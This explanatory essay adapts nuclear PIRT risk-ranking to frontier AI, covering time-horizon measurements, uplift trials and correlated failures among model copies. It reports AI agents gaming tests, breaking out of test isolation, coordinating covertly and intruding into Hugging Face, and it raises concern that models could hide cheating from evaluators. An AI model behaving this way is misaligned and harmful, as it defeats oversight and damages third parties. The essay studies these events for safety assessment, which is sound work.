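where p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a human needs, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, since p is one half when t equals h. Suppose h is 4 hours and k is 1. The model then succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

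Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the figures for successive models. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. By several estimates from 2026, the horizon now doubles about every four months. In the seven months of the fuel exercise, it would grow by a factor of

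2^(7/4) ≈ 3.4

This is easily enough to change an importance score. Suppose a panel has a row for "the model completes, without help, an intrusion that would take an expert 16 hours", and the leading model has a horizon of 5 hours when the panel first meets. With k equal to 1, that model succeeds 24% of the time. If the leading model has a horizon of 17 hours by publication, it succeeds slightly more than half the time.

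Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that the graph leaves out reliability. In the example with a 4-hour horizon at 50%, the 80% horizon is only one hour. This is a good objection to using the graph to predict whether a model can replace an engineer, but somebody breaking into computers may not need reliability if failed attempts have little downside. However, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so retrying could help only on the rest.

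### A ceiling on the measurement

METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. It had posted this warning by May, alongside a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In January, METR (2026) had expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31, but according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five take 16 hours or more. Solving one extra task therefore raises the success rate in that range by 20 percentage points. Giving the model more attempts at the same five tasks would not help much.

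Lee points out that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Testers estimate the limits of a model's ability by finding tasks it can do and tasks it can't, and they were running out of tasks it couldn't do. Testers can therefore know less about the limits of a better model. Analysis choices also matter more when a model approaches the limit of what the tasks can measure. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier ones changed less.

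The growth rate is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long humans take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about five months of progress. If that error scaled every human time by the same factor, it would scale every horizon equally and leave the growth rate unchanged. METR may have had stronger programmers attempt the harder tasks, a bias that would affect the growth rate and that ErnestScribbler could not test.

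METR extended its measurements in November, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the full title of their post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Longer tasks should let METR measure more capable models, but it will probably have to keep adding them. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that leading models get nearly everything right.

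### A laboratory trial as ageing evidence

Panels would want evidence beyond benchmarks. One likely row in an AI panel's ranking table is "the model helps a novice do laboratory work that could lead to a biological weapon". A randomised trial with novices in a physical laboratory is about the best evidence a panel could hope for on that row. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial published.

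In one trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Staff gave participants goals but no instructions. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

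This does not show that the models were useless. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut successes by three quarters or more than doubled them. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% and 40%. They later estimated that, because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The group with language models got further through most of the intermediate steps. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated an improvement of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

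Participants received GPT-5 on day 28 of the 39-day trial and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so most of the work involved earlier models. The trial ended in August 2025, but the paper is dated February 2026, by which time Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

What knowledge score would the trial support? For mid-2025 models used by people with four hours of training, medium seems reasonable. For the models of late 2026 it should probably be low, because there are now two sources of uncertainty and a larger trial would have reduced only one of them. On a logarithmic scale, the interval for the main result corresponds to a standard error of about 0.61. Suppose, as a guess, that changes in the models since then add an independent uncertainty of 0.5. The total is

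√(0.61² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.79

Four times as many participants would have halved the first term and lowered the total to about 0.59, but no number of participants could have lowered it below 0.5. It is also generous to guess that the change is equally likely to go either way, since newer models are more likely to help than to hinder.

Some of the results should stay valid for longer. The success rate of people who had only the internet and the difficulty of learning to handle cells do not depend on the language models. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that reading instructions is a poor substitute for watching someone do the work. A later panel could reuse these findings to help interpret a new model's score on written biology questions. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case, partly because newer tools and more practised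 users may do better.

Knowledge scores can fall for other reasons too. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor. That would lower the knowledge score for any phenomenon that a panel had understood mainly by reading models' reasoning.

### Regular growth across versions

The case for reusing a table depends on regularities that persist from one model to the next. Epoch AI's index is the best-known example. It rates a model as more capable if the model does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. Estimating both together lets Epoch AI compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Since April 2024, the best score has risen almost linearly, by about 15 points a year.

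Anthropic's Opus models rose by 15 points in almost exactly one year, but the steps were uneven:

| Model | Release | Index score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.1 | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 144.3 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.6 | +5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.6 | +5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 156.3 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 158.3 | +2.0 |

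A panel might reasonably have carried most of its capability scores over from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, but it should not have done so from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, although the version number rose by the same amount both times.

The index is too coarse to resolve small differences between models. The confidence intervals for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 almost coincide, and Gemini 3 Pro is about two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in one Epoch AI table but slightly behind it in another. The estimates also shift as Epoch adds benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that seven of its latest additions feed into the index.

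The growth may not stay steady. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses a METR investigation at Anthropic, which concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. The acceleration is much clearer when unreleased models are included, so a trend based on public models may lag behind what developers already have. If the time horizon also began to double twice as fast, it would grow 11-fold during a seven-month exercise.

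Naam argues in the other direction in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He says OpenAI's internal 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's graph predict. This deserves attention because real work is less tidy than a benchmark task, but a few months of one company's data cannot establish a trend. If Naam is right, table rows about messy work would go out of date more slowly than rows about tasks that a computer can check.

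### Whether the order of the rows survives

A family of models could improve at a steady rate while the ranking of its dangers changed completely. Suppose that harm A is now eight times as large as harm B. If both double every four months, A stays eight times as large and the panel's order holds for every later version. But if A doubles once a year and B every four months, they are equal when

8 × 2^(t/12) = 2^(t/4)

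with t in months. The solution is 18 months, and after that B is larger. An average of the two could look perfectly regular throughout. To rank a family of models, then, a panel needs to know how fast each row is changing as well as how large it is.

METR offers some evidence that rows may grow together, which would preserve their order. It found similar exponential trends in fields outside software, although the time horizons differed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models still do worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that ability is lower on such tasks, but the growth rate could still be the same. Naam's data are more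 direct evidence about the rate, and they suggest that it differs.

Some weaknesses may last through several versions. Epoch had models play a complicated board game repeatedly to see whether they improved with practice, and by July 2026 it had found little evidence that they did. A panel could give this limitation more weight if it persisted through several releases, but the benchmark was introduced only that summer, so it cannot yet show whether the limitation persists.

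### Behaviours across versions

A panel cannot learn how a model tends to behave from a capability index. To track sycophancy, for instance, it would need results from the same questions, harness and marking for every version. In Gringras's experiment, changing the answer format reversed the order of two models. If a developer reports less sycophancy in a new version but has also changed the test, the new test may explain the reported improvement.

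METR has tracked cheating on tests across model releases in one harness. The row "cheats on tasks" was worth keeping, but a score based on earlier models would have been too low for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest cheating rate METR (2026) had found.

A fall in the rate would be harder to interpret. The Decoder reports that METR was somewhat reassured by how obvious Sol's bad behaviour was, because it suggested that testers would also notice more serious problems. METR might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. Before lowering the importance score and raising the knowledge score, a panel that saw cheating vanish in the next version would need some other way to tell whether the model had stopped cheating or had become better at hiding it.

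Emergent misalignment also carried over unevenly from one model to another. Past versions therefore seem to be a decent guide to which phenomena belong in the table, but a much poorer guide to their scores. Reusing the list would save a panel a lot of work, even if the panel had to retest every phenomenon.

### How reactors handle changes

Reactor designs change too, but the changes follow a procedure. A US plant owner must evaluate a change to the plant before making it. If the change would more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident, for example, the owner needs the NRC's approval first. Safety calculations have similar controls, such as the frozen code in CSAU.

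When fuel vendors proposed chromium-coated cladding, higher enrichment and longer use of the fuel, the NRC convened its recent PIRT panels to identify what each change might affect. A seven-month panel is slow for the vendor, but the design under review is still the same one when the panel finishes.

METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before release. In a preliminary evaluation under an agreement with Anthropic, METR ran five tasks and looked mainly at whether the model would speed up AI research. It did not assess the model's alignment or set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. Ten days is far too short for a PIRT like the NRC's.

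The deadline is short because developers compete, not because of the technology. Weights don't corrode or swell, so a developer could store a version unchanged for seven months far more easily than a utility could keep a reactor in one condition. But the developer would have to hold back the model while its competitors released theirs.

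## What deployed copies show

A developer that can store a model version unchanged can also copy it. The PIRTs described so far mostly treat one plant as the system. The gas-cooled reactor panel, for example, used the radiation dose at the site boundary as its highest figure of merit. A second reactor of the same design would take years to build, and the helium flow in its core would not affect the first reactor.

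A model version is a file, so a company can run thousands of instances of it at once, each with its own prompt and conversation. They all have the same weights and the same faults from training. They can also affect one another, because one instance's output can become another's input. If the developer publishes the weights, other people can run the model and alter it. A panel that scores the model as if there were only one instance leaves these possibilities out of its scenario.

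### The arithmetic of shared causes

Engineers protect important functions with redundancy, for example by installing three pumps where one would do. AI developers do something similar when they have several models check the same piece of work. Suppose that three checkers each miss 5% of faults. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given fault is

0.05³ = 0.000125

or 0.0125%, which is one fault in 8,000.

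Now suppose that half of each checker's misses have a shared cause, such as a type of fault that all three learned to overlook in training. The shared cause defeats all three checkers 2.5% of the time, and each also misses 2.5% of faults for reasons of its own. The chance that all three miss is then

0.025 + 0.975 × 0.025³ ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5%, which is 200 times higher. Three checkers are now only twice as good as one. Seven more of the same kind would hardly help, since the shared cause would defeat them too.

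This is a common-cause failure, in which several units fail for the same reason. The beta factor is the share of a unit's failures that have a common cause, and it is 0.5 in this example. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the beta factor is still the default way to represent common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems.

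*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the same idea to three AI agents, which are models that take actions through tools. The agents vote, so the system fails if at least two of them are wrong. With the numbers above, the vote would be wrong 0.7% of the time if the agents failed independently and 2.7% of the time if they shared a cause of failure. The shared cause makes failure about four times as likely here, compared with 200 times in the earlier example, because a majority vote is much less reliable than "at least one of three" even when the agents are independent. The program that counts the votes can also fail, and adding agents doesn't reduce that risk.

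### How often models fail together

The value of 0.5 was invented, but tests of two copies of one model suggest what the real figure might be. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran two instances of Mistral Small, a small model, on 6,000 retail and financial tasks such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Ordinary code, rather than a model, marked the results. The first instance failed 39.4% of the tasks and the second failed 37.2%. If the failures had been independent, both instances would have failed on 14.6% of the tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. Of the tasks that at least one instance failed, both failed 90%.

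The second instance received the first one's output, so some of the overlap could come from mistakes the first one passed on. But Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran designs in which the instances never saw each other's work, and the overlap was still above 80%.

Two instances can fail many of the same tasks without sharing a flaw, because some tasks are harder and even unrelated models would tend to fail them. When Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced the second instance with a model from a different company, the overlap fell from 90% to 79%. Using the same model twice increased the overlap, but most of it remained with two different models.

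Larger studies also find that different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. This measure excludes agreement on correct answers.

| Dataset | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
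| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or shared a basic design. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and, where they knew it, design, so a panel cannot assume that the problem will go away as models improve. The panel also cannot rely on the models' names to tell which ones will share errors. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

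Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this overlap does to a panel of checkers. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. Kohli converted the average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

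n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If φ stayed the same, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of these errors may have been reasonable readings. But differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. Human annotators' errors on the same dataset also overlapped, but less, and Kohli gives a figure of 5.8 for them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten other AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove their shared errors.

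A majority vote can be less accurate than a single good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the votes alone didn't show which one.

### Why pairs are not enough

It might seem that a panel could measure the overlap between each pair of checkers and work out the rest. This does not work. Suppose three checkers each fail 50 out of 100 tasks, and each pair fails together on 25. The failures could fall in either of these ways:

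| Checkers that fail | Tasks in case 1 | Tasks in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25 |
| Exactly one | 75 (25 for each checker) | 0 |
| Exactly two | 0 | 75 (25 for each pair) |
| All three | 25 | 0 |

Measuring any single checker or pair gives the same result in both cases, but all three fail together on a quarter of the tasks in case 1 and on none in case 2.

Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind in real models. He tested 67 language models on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems. A standard statistical model fitted to pairs of the language models predicted only about 2%. The 5.2% comes from 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but that whole range is above the prediction.

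The importance of a PIRT row such as "the checker misses a planted fault" therefore depends on how all the deployed checkers fail together. The panel could test one checker perfectly and still not know how important the row is.

### The Hugging Face incident

Copies can work together as well as fail in the same places. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the scale of the incident.

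OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were instances of a single internal research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that pooling their work amplified the agents' capabilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone".

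A ranking made for a single agent would probably have had rows for parts of this. METR had already caught Sol cheating on tests in June, and any panel would have listed the ability to break into computers. But a scenario with one instance cannot have a row for instances that should be separate pooling their work, so the ranking would have missed another interaction, this time between copies of the same model.

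An invented example shows how far off a single-agent score could be. Suppose that one agent in a thousand discovers some dangerous trick. A panel that tested agents one at a time would reasonably give the trick a low score. Among 1,200 agents working independently, an average of 1.2 would find it. The chance that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

If the agents share what they find, all 1,200 have the trick 70% of the time, an average of about 840 agents, even though no individual agent has become more capable.

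A panel could have chosen a scenario with many agents, and might then have foreseen this. According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, a 2025 survey and a 2026 report had already listed correlated failure among agents built on the same model. Correlated failure is different from cooperation, but a panel that discussed it might well have thought of cooperation too.

OpenAI also had direct evidence, because one of its teams saw agents using an improvised message board in late May, about six weeks before the tests that led to the attack. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that observation was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. So someone could have added the row in time, but they would also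 have had to give it a high score based on a few odd observations.

### What the incident cannot tell a panel

Incidents like this one are hard to use for setting a panel's scores or checking an expert ranking. About 58% of the agents (700 of 1,200) joined the attack, but that is a poor estimate of how often agents will join one when they have the opportunity. The agents were reading each other's messages, and over 90% of those active on the board during the attack quickly joined it, so the 700 decisions are closer to one observation than to 700. A panel would also need to know how many tests of similar size had passed without an attack, and the reports do not give that number. The agents were also running with reduced safeguards, so the rate in ordinary use could be very different.

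The causes are also uncertain. OpenAI names four contributing patterns, including cheating on tests and persisting at tasks that seemed impossible. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI identified the patterns after the incident, and all four were present in it. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour or whether it belonged to a broader pattern, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions. They also could not run the main model, so they could not remove a suspected cause and see whether the agents still attacked.

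They also disclose that OpenAI set the dates and could redact non-public information, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. There was far too much material to read in six days, so they relied heavily on instances of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Sol was one of the models under investigation, and it made errors that took them some time to catch. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including of whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

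Finally, incident counts leave out the incidents that no one noticed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect its own agents to it until 20 July. A smaller company with weaker monitoring might never have found out, or might have blamed human hackers.

The nuclear industry has better records of this kind. According to NRC guidance, staff at the Idaho National Laboratory search plants' event reports and equipment failure records for failures with a common cause. They enter these in a database that analysts use to estimate quantities like the beta factor. An AI database could support similar estimates only if companies reported minor failures as well as alarming ones, and said how many instances had been running.

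### Defects that reactors share

Reactors in a fleet also share designs and faults. In late 2021, the French utility EDF found cracks in emergency cooling pipes at its Civaux plant. It took all four reactors of that design out of service and later found similar cracks in reactors of another type. A PIRT for one of those plants would not have shown that several of the country's reactors could be out of service in the same winter.

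Nuclear engineers have methods for analyzing failures with a shared cause. An NRC report on risk models tells analysts to group components that are likely to fail for the same reason, usually because they have the same manufacturer, maintenance or environment. It also covers failures that affect more than one reactor unit. The one-plant boundary is therefore a choice that suits most of the questions PIRT panels have been asked, and an AI panel could choose a different boundary.

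Pipes of the same design differ slightly in their welds and age at different rates, so some crack years before others and give a warning. Copies of a model version lack this variation because they all have exactly the same weights from the first day.

A company can fix a model much faster than EDF could replace its pipes if all the copies are on its own servers. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the main model involved. It could do this because it had never released them.

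Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy. The developer can release a corrected version but cannot make people use it or delete the old one. People can also change the weights, as researchers did in several of the emergent misalignment experiments. A panel's scores for the original would not apply to an altered model, and the panel might not know it existed.

Altered models can still keep the original's faults. Kim and colleagues compared a Llama model that handles images with the text-only model Meta based it on. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. These results don't rule out the worst combination for a safety panel, a modified model that has lost the original's safeguards but kept its blind spots.

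### Copies as experimental subjects

Exact copies are also a great advantage for research, because a researcher with access to a model can start every trial from identical weights. To study a loss-of-coolant accident in a real core, engineers had to build the LOFT reactor, and every test changed the equipment a little.

Bhardwaj and colleagues used unchanged copies of a model to check their own experiment. In one three-agent design, they kept two instances of Mistral Small the same and changed only the third agent. If anything else had drifted between runs, the overlap between the two unchanged instances should have changed. It was 83%, 84% and 85% in the three conditions, and they found no difference in any of their 15 statistical comparisons.

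Such trials are also cheap. Chen puts the cost of all his reported experiments at about $270. Large samples make the results precise. The 36.3% joint failure rate for Mistral Small, measured over 6,000 tasks, has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, whereas 100 tasks would give nearly 5. For a narrow question, such as how often two instances of one version miss the same fault in a given harness, a panel could raise the knowledge level from low to high within days, which is possible for few reactor phenomena. The answer may not hold for the next version or a different harness, but the panel can repeat the measurement at little cost.

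Treating each copy as a separate trial works less well for studying what copies do together. When 1,200 agents work separately, they provide 1,200 trials of whether one agent will cheat, but a group of 1,200 provides only one trial of whether the agents will organise themselves. Thirty trials of the group would take 36,000 agents, and the transcripts from the July incident were often many millions of tokens long. Researchers could start with smaller groups, but they do not yet know whether a group of 50 behaves like a group of 1,200.

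Access is the other constraint. Published weights are the easiest to study, since anyone with suitable computers can run as many trials as they like, but nobody can withdraw them after release. By contrast, OpenAI had restricted access to the main model in the July incident, and told Wijk and colleagues that even its own researchers could not query it.

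## Expert rankings of AI risks and research questions

A PIRT collects expert opinions, which researchers can gather about a model even if they cannot run it. Nobody appears to have published a PIRT of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its day. A developer may have made one privately, or someone may have published an equivalent under another name. In the closest published work, groups asked experts which AI risks or research questions matter most. None of these groups followed the PIRT procedure, but their results give some idea of the difficulties an AI panel would face.

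### A survey of 53 experts

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) ranked areas of research on AI reliability and security to show funders where money would reduce risk most. They listed 105 areas and invited 515 people to rate them, starting with researchers who had written papers typical of each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people responded.

Respondents chose the subjects they knew and rated the areas within them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements. The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues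 multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. These were the top five areas, with the number of raters in brackets:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
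| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Evaluations of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The area in first place concerns forecasting which abilities will appear as models grow. Its importance score comes from three people who all answered 5. A fourth person rated its tractability but not its importance. If that person had answered "neutral", which counts as 3, the average importance would have been 4.5 and the promise score

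4.5 × 4.25 ≈ 19.1

The area would then have fallen from first place to a tie for fourth.

The 105 areas received 546 assessments, or about five each. The area with the most raters, 16, was detecting capabilities that nobody has measured or that a model hides. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking because two or fewer people had rated their importance or tractability. These included every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, along with tests of how well AI can automate AI research, which METR has since made the focus of a pre-release evaluation. A reader who saw only the final ranking might think these areas were low priorities, but too few people had rated them to tell. O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as only directional.

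Respondents rated only the areas they knew, so different people scored different areas. Suppose two areas each deserve 4 for importance and 4 for tractability, but the people who rate the first tend to score importance half a point too high, and those who rate the second half a point too low. The promise scores are then 18 and 14, which is the gap in this survey between 10th place and 37th.

Reactor panelists also skip tables outside their expertise. In the gas-cooled reactor exercise, two panelists submitted a joint table that covered only normal operation and events affecting the chain reaction. But the NRC printed the individual tables in an appendix, so a reader can see who scored what.

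People may also overrate their own specialities, which O'Brien and colleagues could not check because the survey was anonymous. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales, which is about what one would expect from people assessing their own fields. But the three people who rated the importance of "optimization and loss landscape analysis" gave it an average of 2.00, and it came last of the 76 ranked areas. Such analysis is the kind of theory that advocates of learning mechanics hope will eventually explain neural networks.

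### Tractability is not knowledge

A PIRT gives an important phenomenon higher research priority when its knowledge score is low, whereas this survey ranks an important area lower when its tractability score is low. An important problem that nobody understands or knows how to study would therefore come near the top of a PIRT but could come well down the survey's ranking.

Eliciting latent knowledge, the study of how to get a model to report what it actually knows, scored 4.25 for importance but 3.25 for tractability, and ranked 39th. Access control and interface hardening, which concerns who and what can reach a model's weights, ranked 44th. Only two areas scored higher for importance, but its tractability score was 2.75. Engineers already know much about controlling access to computers, and O'Brien and colleagues describe this area as applied security engineering that probably needs more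 money and more than two years. A low tractability score can therefore indicate ignorance, expense or both, and a panel could not convert it into a knowledge score without asking the raters what they meant.

The seven-expert panel on fires at nuclear plants avoided this ambiguity. Olivier and Nowlen explain that it gave separate scores for importance, knowledge, and the feasibility of obtaining new data. For most of the fires it considered, the panel rated manual firefighting as high in importance and low or medium in knowledge. For the control-room fire, it also rated the feasibility of getting better data as low. The NRC could see from these scores that the subject was important and that research on it would be difficult. Multiplying importance by feasibility would have produced a low number that hid the subject's importance.

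The survey also lacks a single figure of merit. O'Brien and colleagues compare its threshold for severe harm to the NRC's numerical safety goals for reactors, but the threshold combines deaths with money and covers harm from any AI system by any route. One respondent might have been thinking of a terrorist with a chatbot and another of a failure in software that runs a power grid. They could give the same area different scores even if they agreed on every fact about both scenarios.

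The importance statement is about the benefit of solving a problem, whereas a PIRT scores the effect of a phenomenon. A serious danger could score low in the survey if the respondent expected another safeguard to prevent most of the harm.

For these reasons, a panel could not copy the survey's scores into a PIRT. The list of areas would be more useful, since many of them suggest a phenomenon to include in the table. O'Brien and colleagues consulted about 15 experts to draw up the list, but it still had gaps, and respondents suggested 16 more research directions. One respondent also warned that it may be feasible to detect capabilities researchers already suspect, but much harder to find unexpected ones.

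### Checking a list of security risks against incidents

OWASP, a software security nonprofit, publishes a list of the ten most important security risks in software built on large language models. Practitioners vote on the order. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared the vote with a record of real incidents. Both help lead the project that produces the list, and they describe their analysis as exploratory and separate from the official release.

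About 29 practitioners had scored 20 candidate risks. To build a second ranking, Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 incident records from three public databases of software vulnerabilities and from AIAAIC, a collection of harms and controversies involving AI. Three language models read each of the 6,639 incidents in the final set and chose the category that fitted it best.

The models made many mistakes, so the raw counts needed correcting. A human reviewer labelled 1,200 incidents to serve as an answer key, and further hand checks helped to measure the models' precision. Precision is the share of incidents in a category that really belong there. It was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads. It was only 13% for weaknesses in vector stores, databases that hold text as lists of numbers. Recall is the share of a category's true incidents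 that the models found. Roughly,

true number ≈ labelled number × precision / recall

so 100 labelled incidents with a precision of 13% and a recall of 50% suggest about 26 true ones. Lambros and Wilson used a range of plausible values for precision and recall instead of single figures, and calculated a range of plausible ranks for each risk.

Some of the inputs were close to guesses. Recall on the AIAAIC records was not measured for 16 of the 20 categories and was assumed to be around 1%. If the models put ten incidents from these records in a category and five belong there, the estimated number of true incidents is 500 at 1% recall and 250 at 2%.

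The resulting ranks are very uncertain. Lambros and Wilson give each one a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% probability of containing the true rank if their model is right. The disclosure of sensitive information ranked near the top, with an interval of about 1 to 6, but most intervals covered ten or more of the 20 places. These five risks showed the largest disagreements, with the intervals in brackets:

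| Risk | Rank from experts | Rank from incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Persistent memory poisoning (corrupting what a model stores between sessions) | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| Exploiting the interface between a model and its tools | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Weaponized abuse of language models | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

Lambros and Wilson compared the two rankings overall using a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Chance could therefore explain all the agreement, but the interval is also consistent with moderate agreement beyond chance.

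### Why the experts and the incidents disagreed

Lambros and Wilson offer a reasonable explanation for each of the five disagreements. Developers defend their software against prompt injection, so relatively few successful attacks reach the public databases. The experts could still be right to rank prompt injection first if there would be far more successful attacks without those defences. An incident count measures only how often something goes wrong with the defences in place. A PIRT panel would have to say in its scenario whether the defences are working.

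Memory poisoning and attacks on tool interfaces are so new that there are few recorded incidents. For risks like these, a low incident count is weak evidence about the future, so it makes sense to rely more on the experts.

The other two disagreements are largely about overlapping categories. A political deepfake is both misinformation and an abuse of AI as a weapon, and because it is a video, it could also fit a third category. The models had to choose one, so their tendency to favor some categories over others affected all three counts. About 38% of the 1,200 incidents in the answer key fit none of the 20 categories, often because they involved another kind of AI, such as facial recognition.

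An incident ranking also counts a minor leak and a major breach as one incident each, so it measures frequency, whereas a PIRT's importance score measures the effect on an outcome. The OWASP list has no column for how much is known about each risk. Its credible intervals partly make up for this, since a risk whose rank could be anywhere from 6 to 20 is one whose frequency is poorly known.

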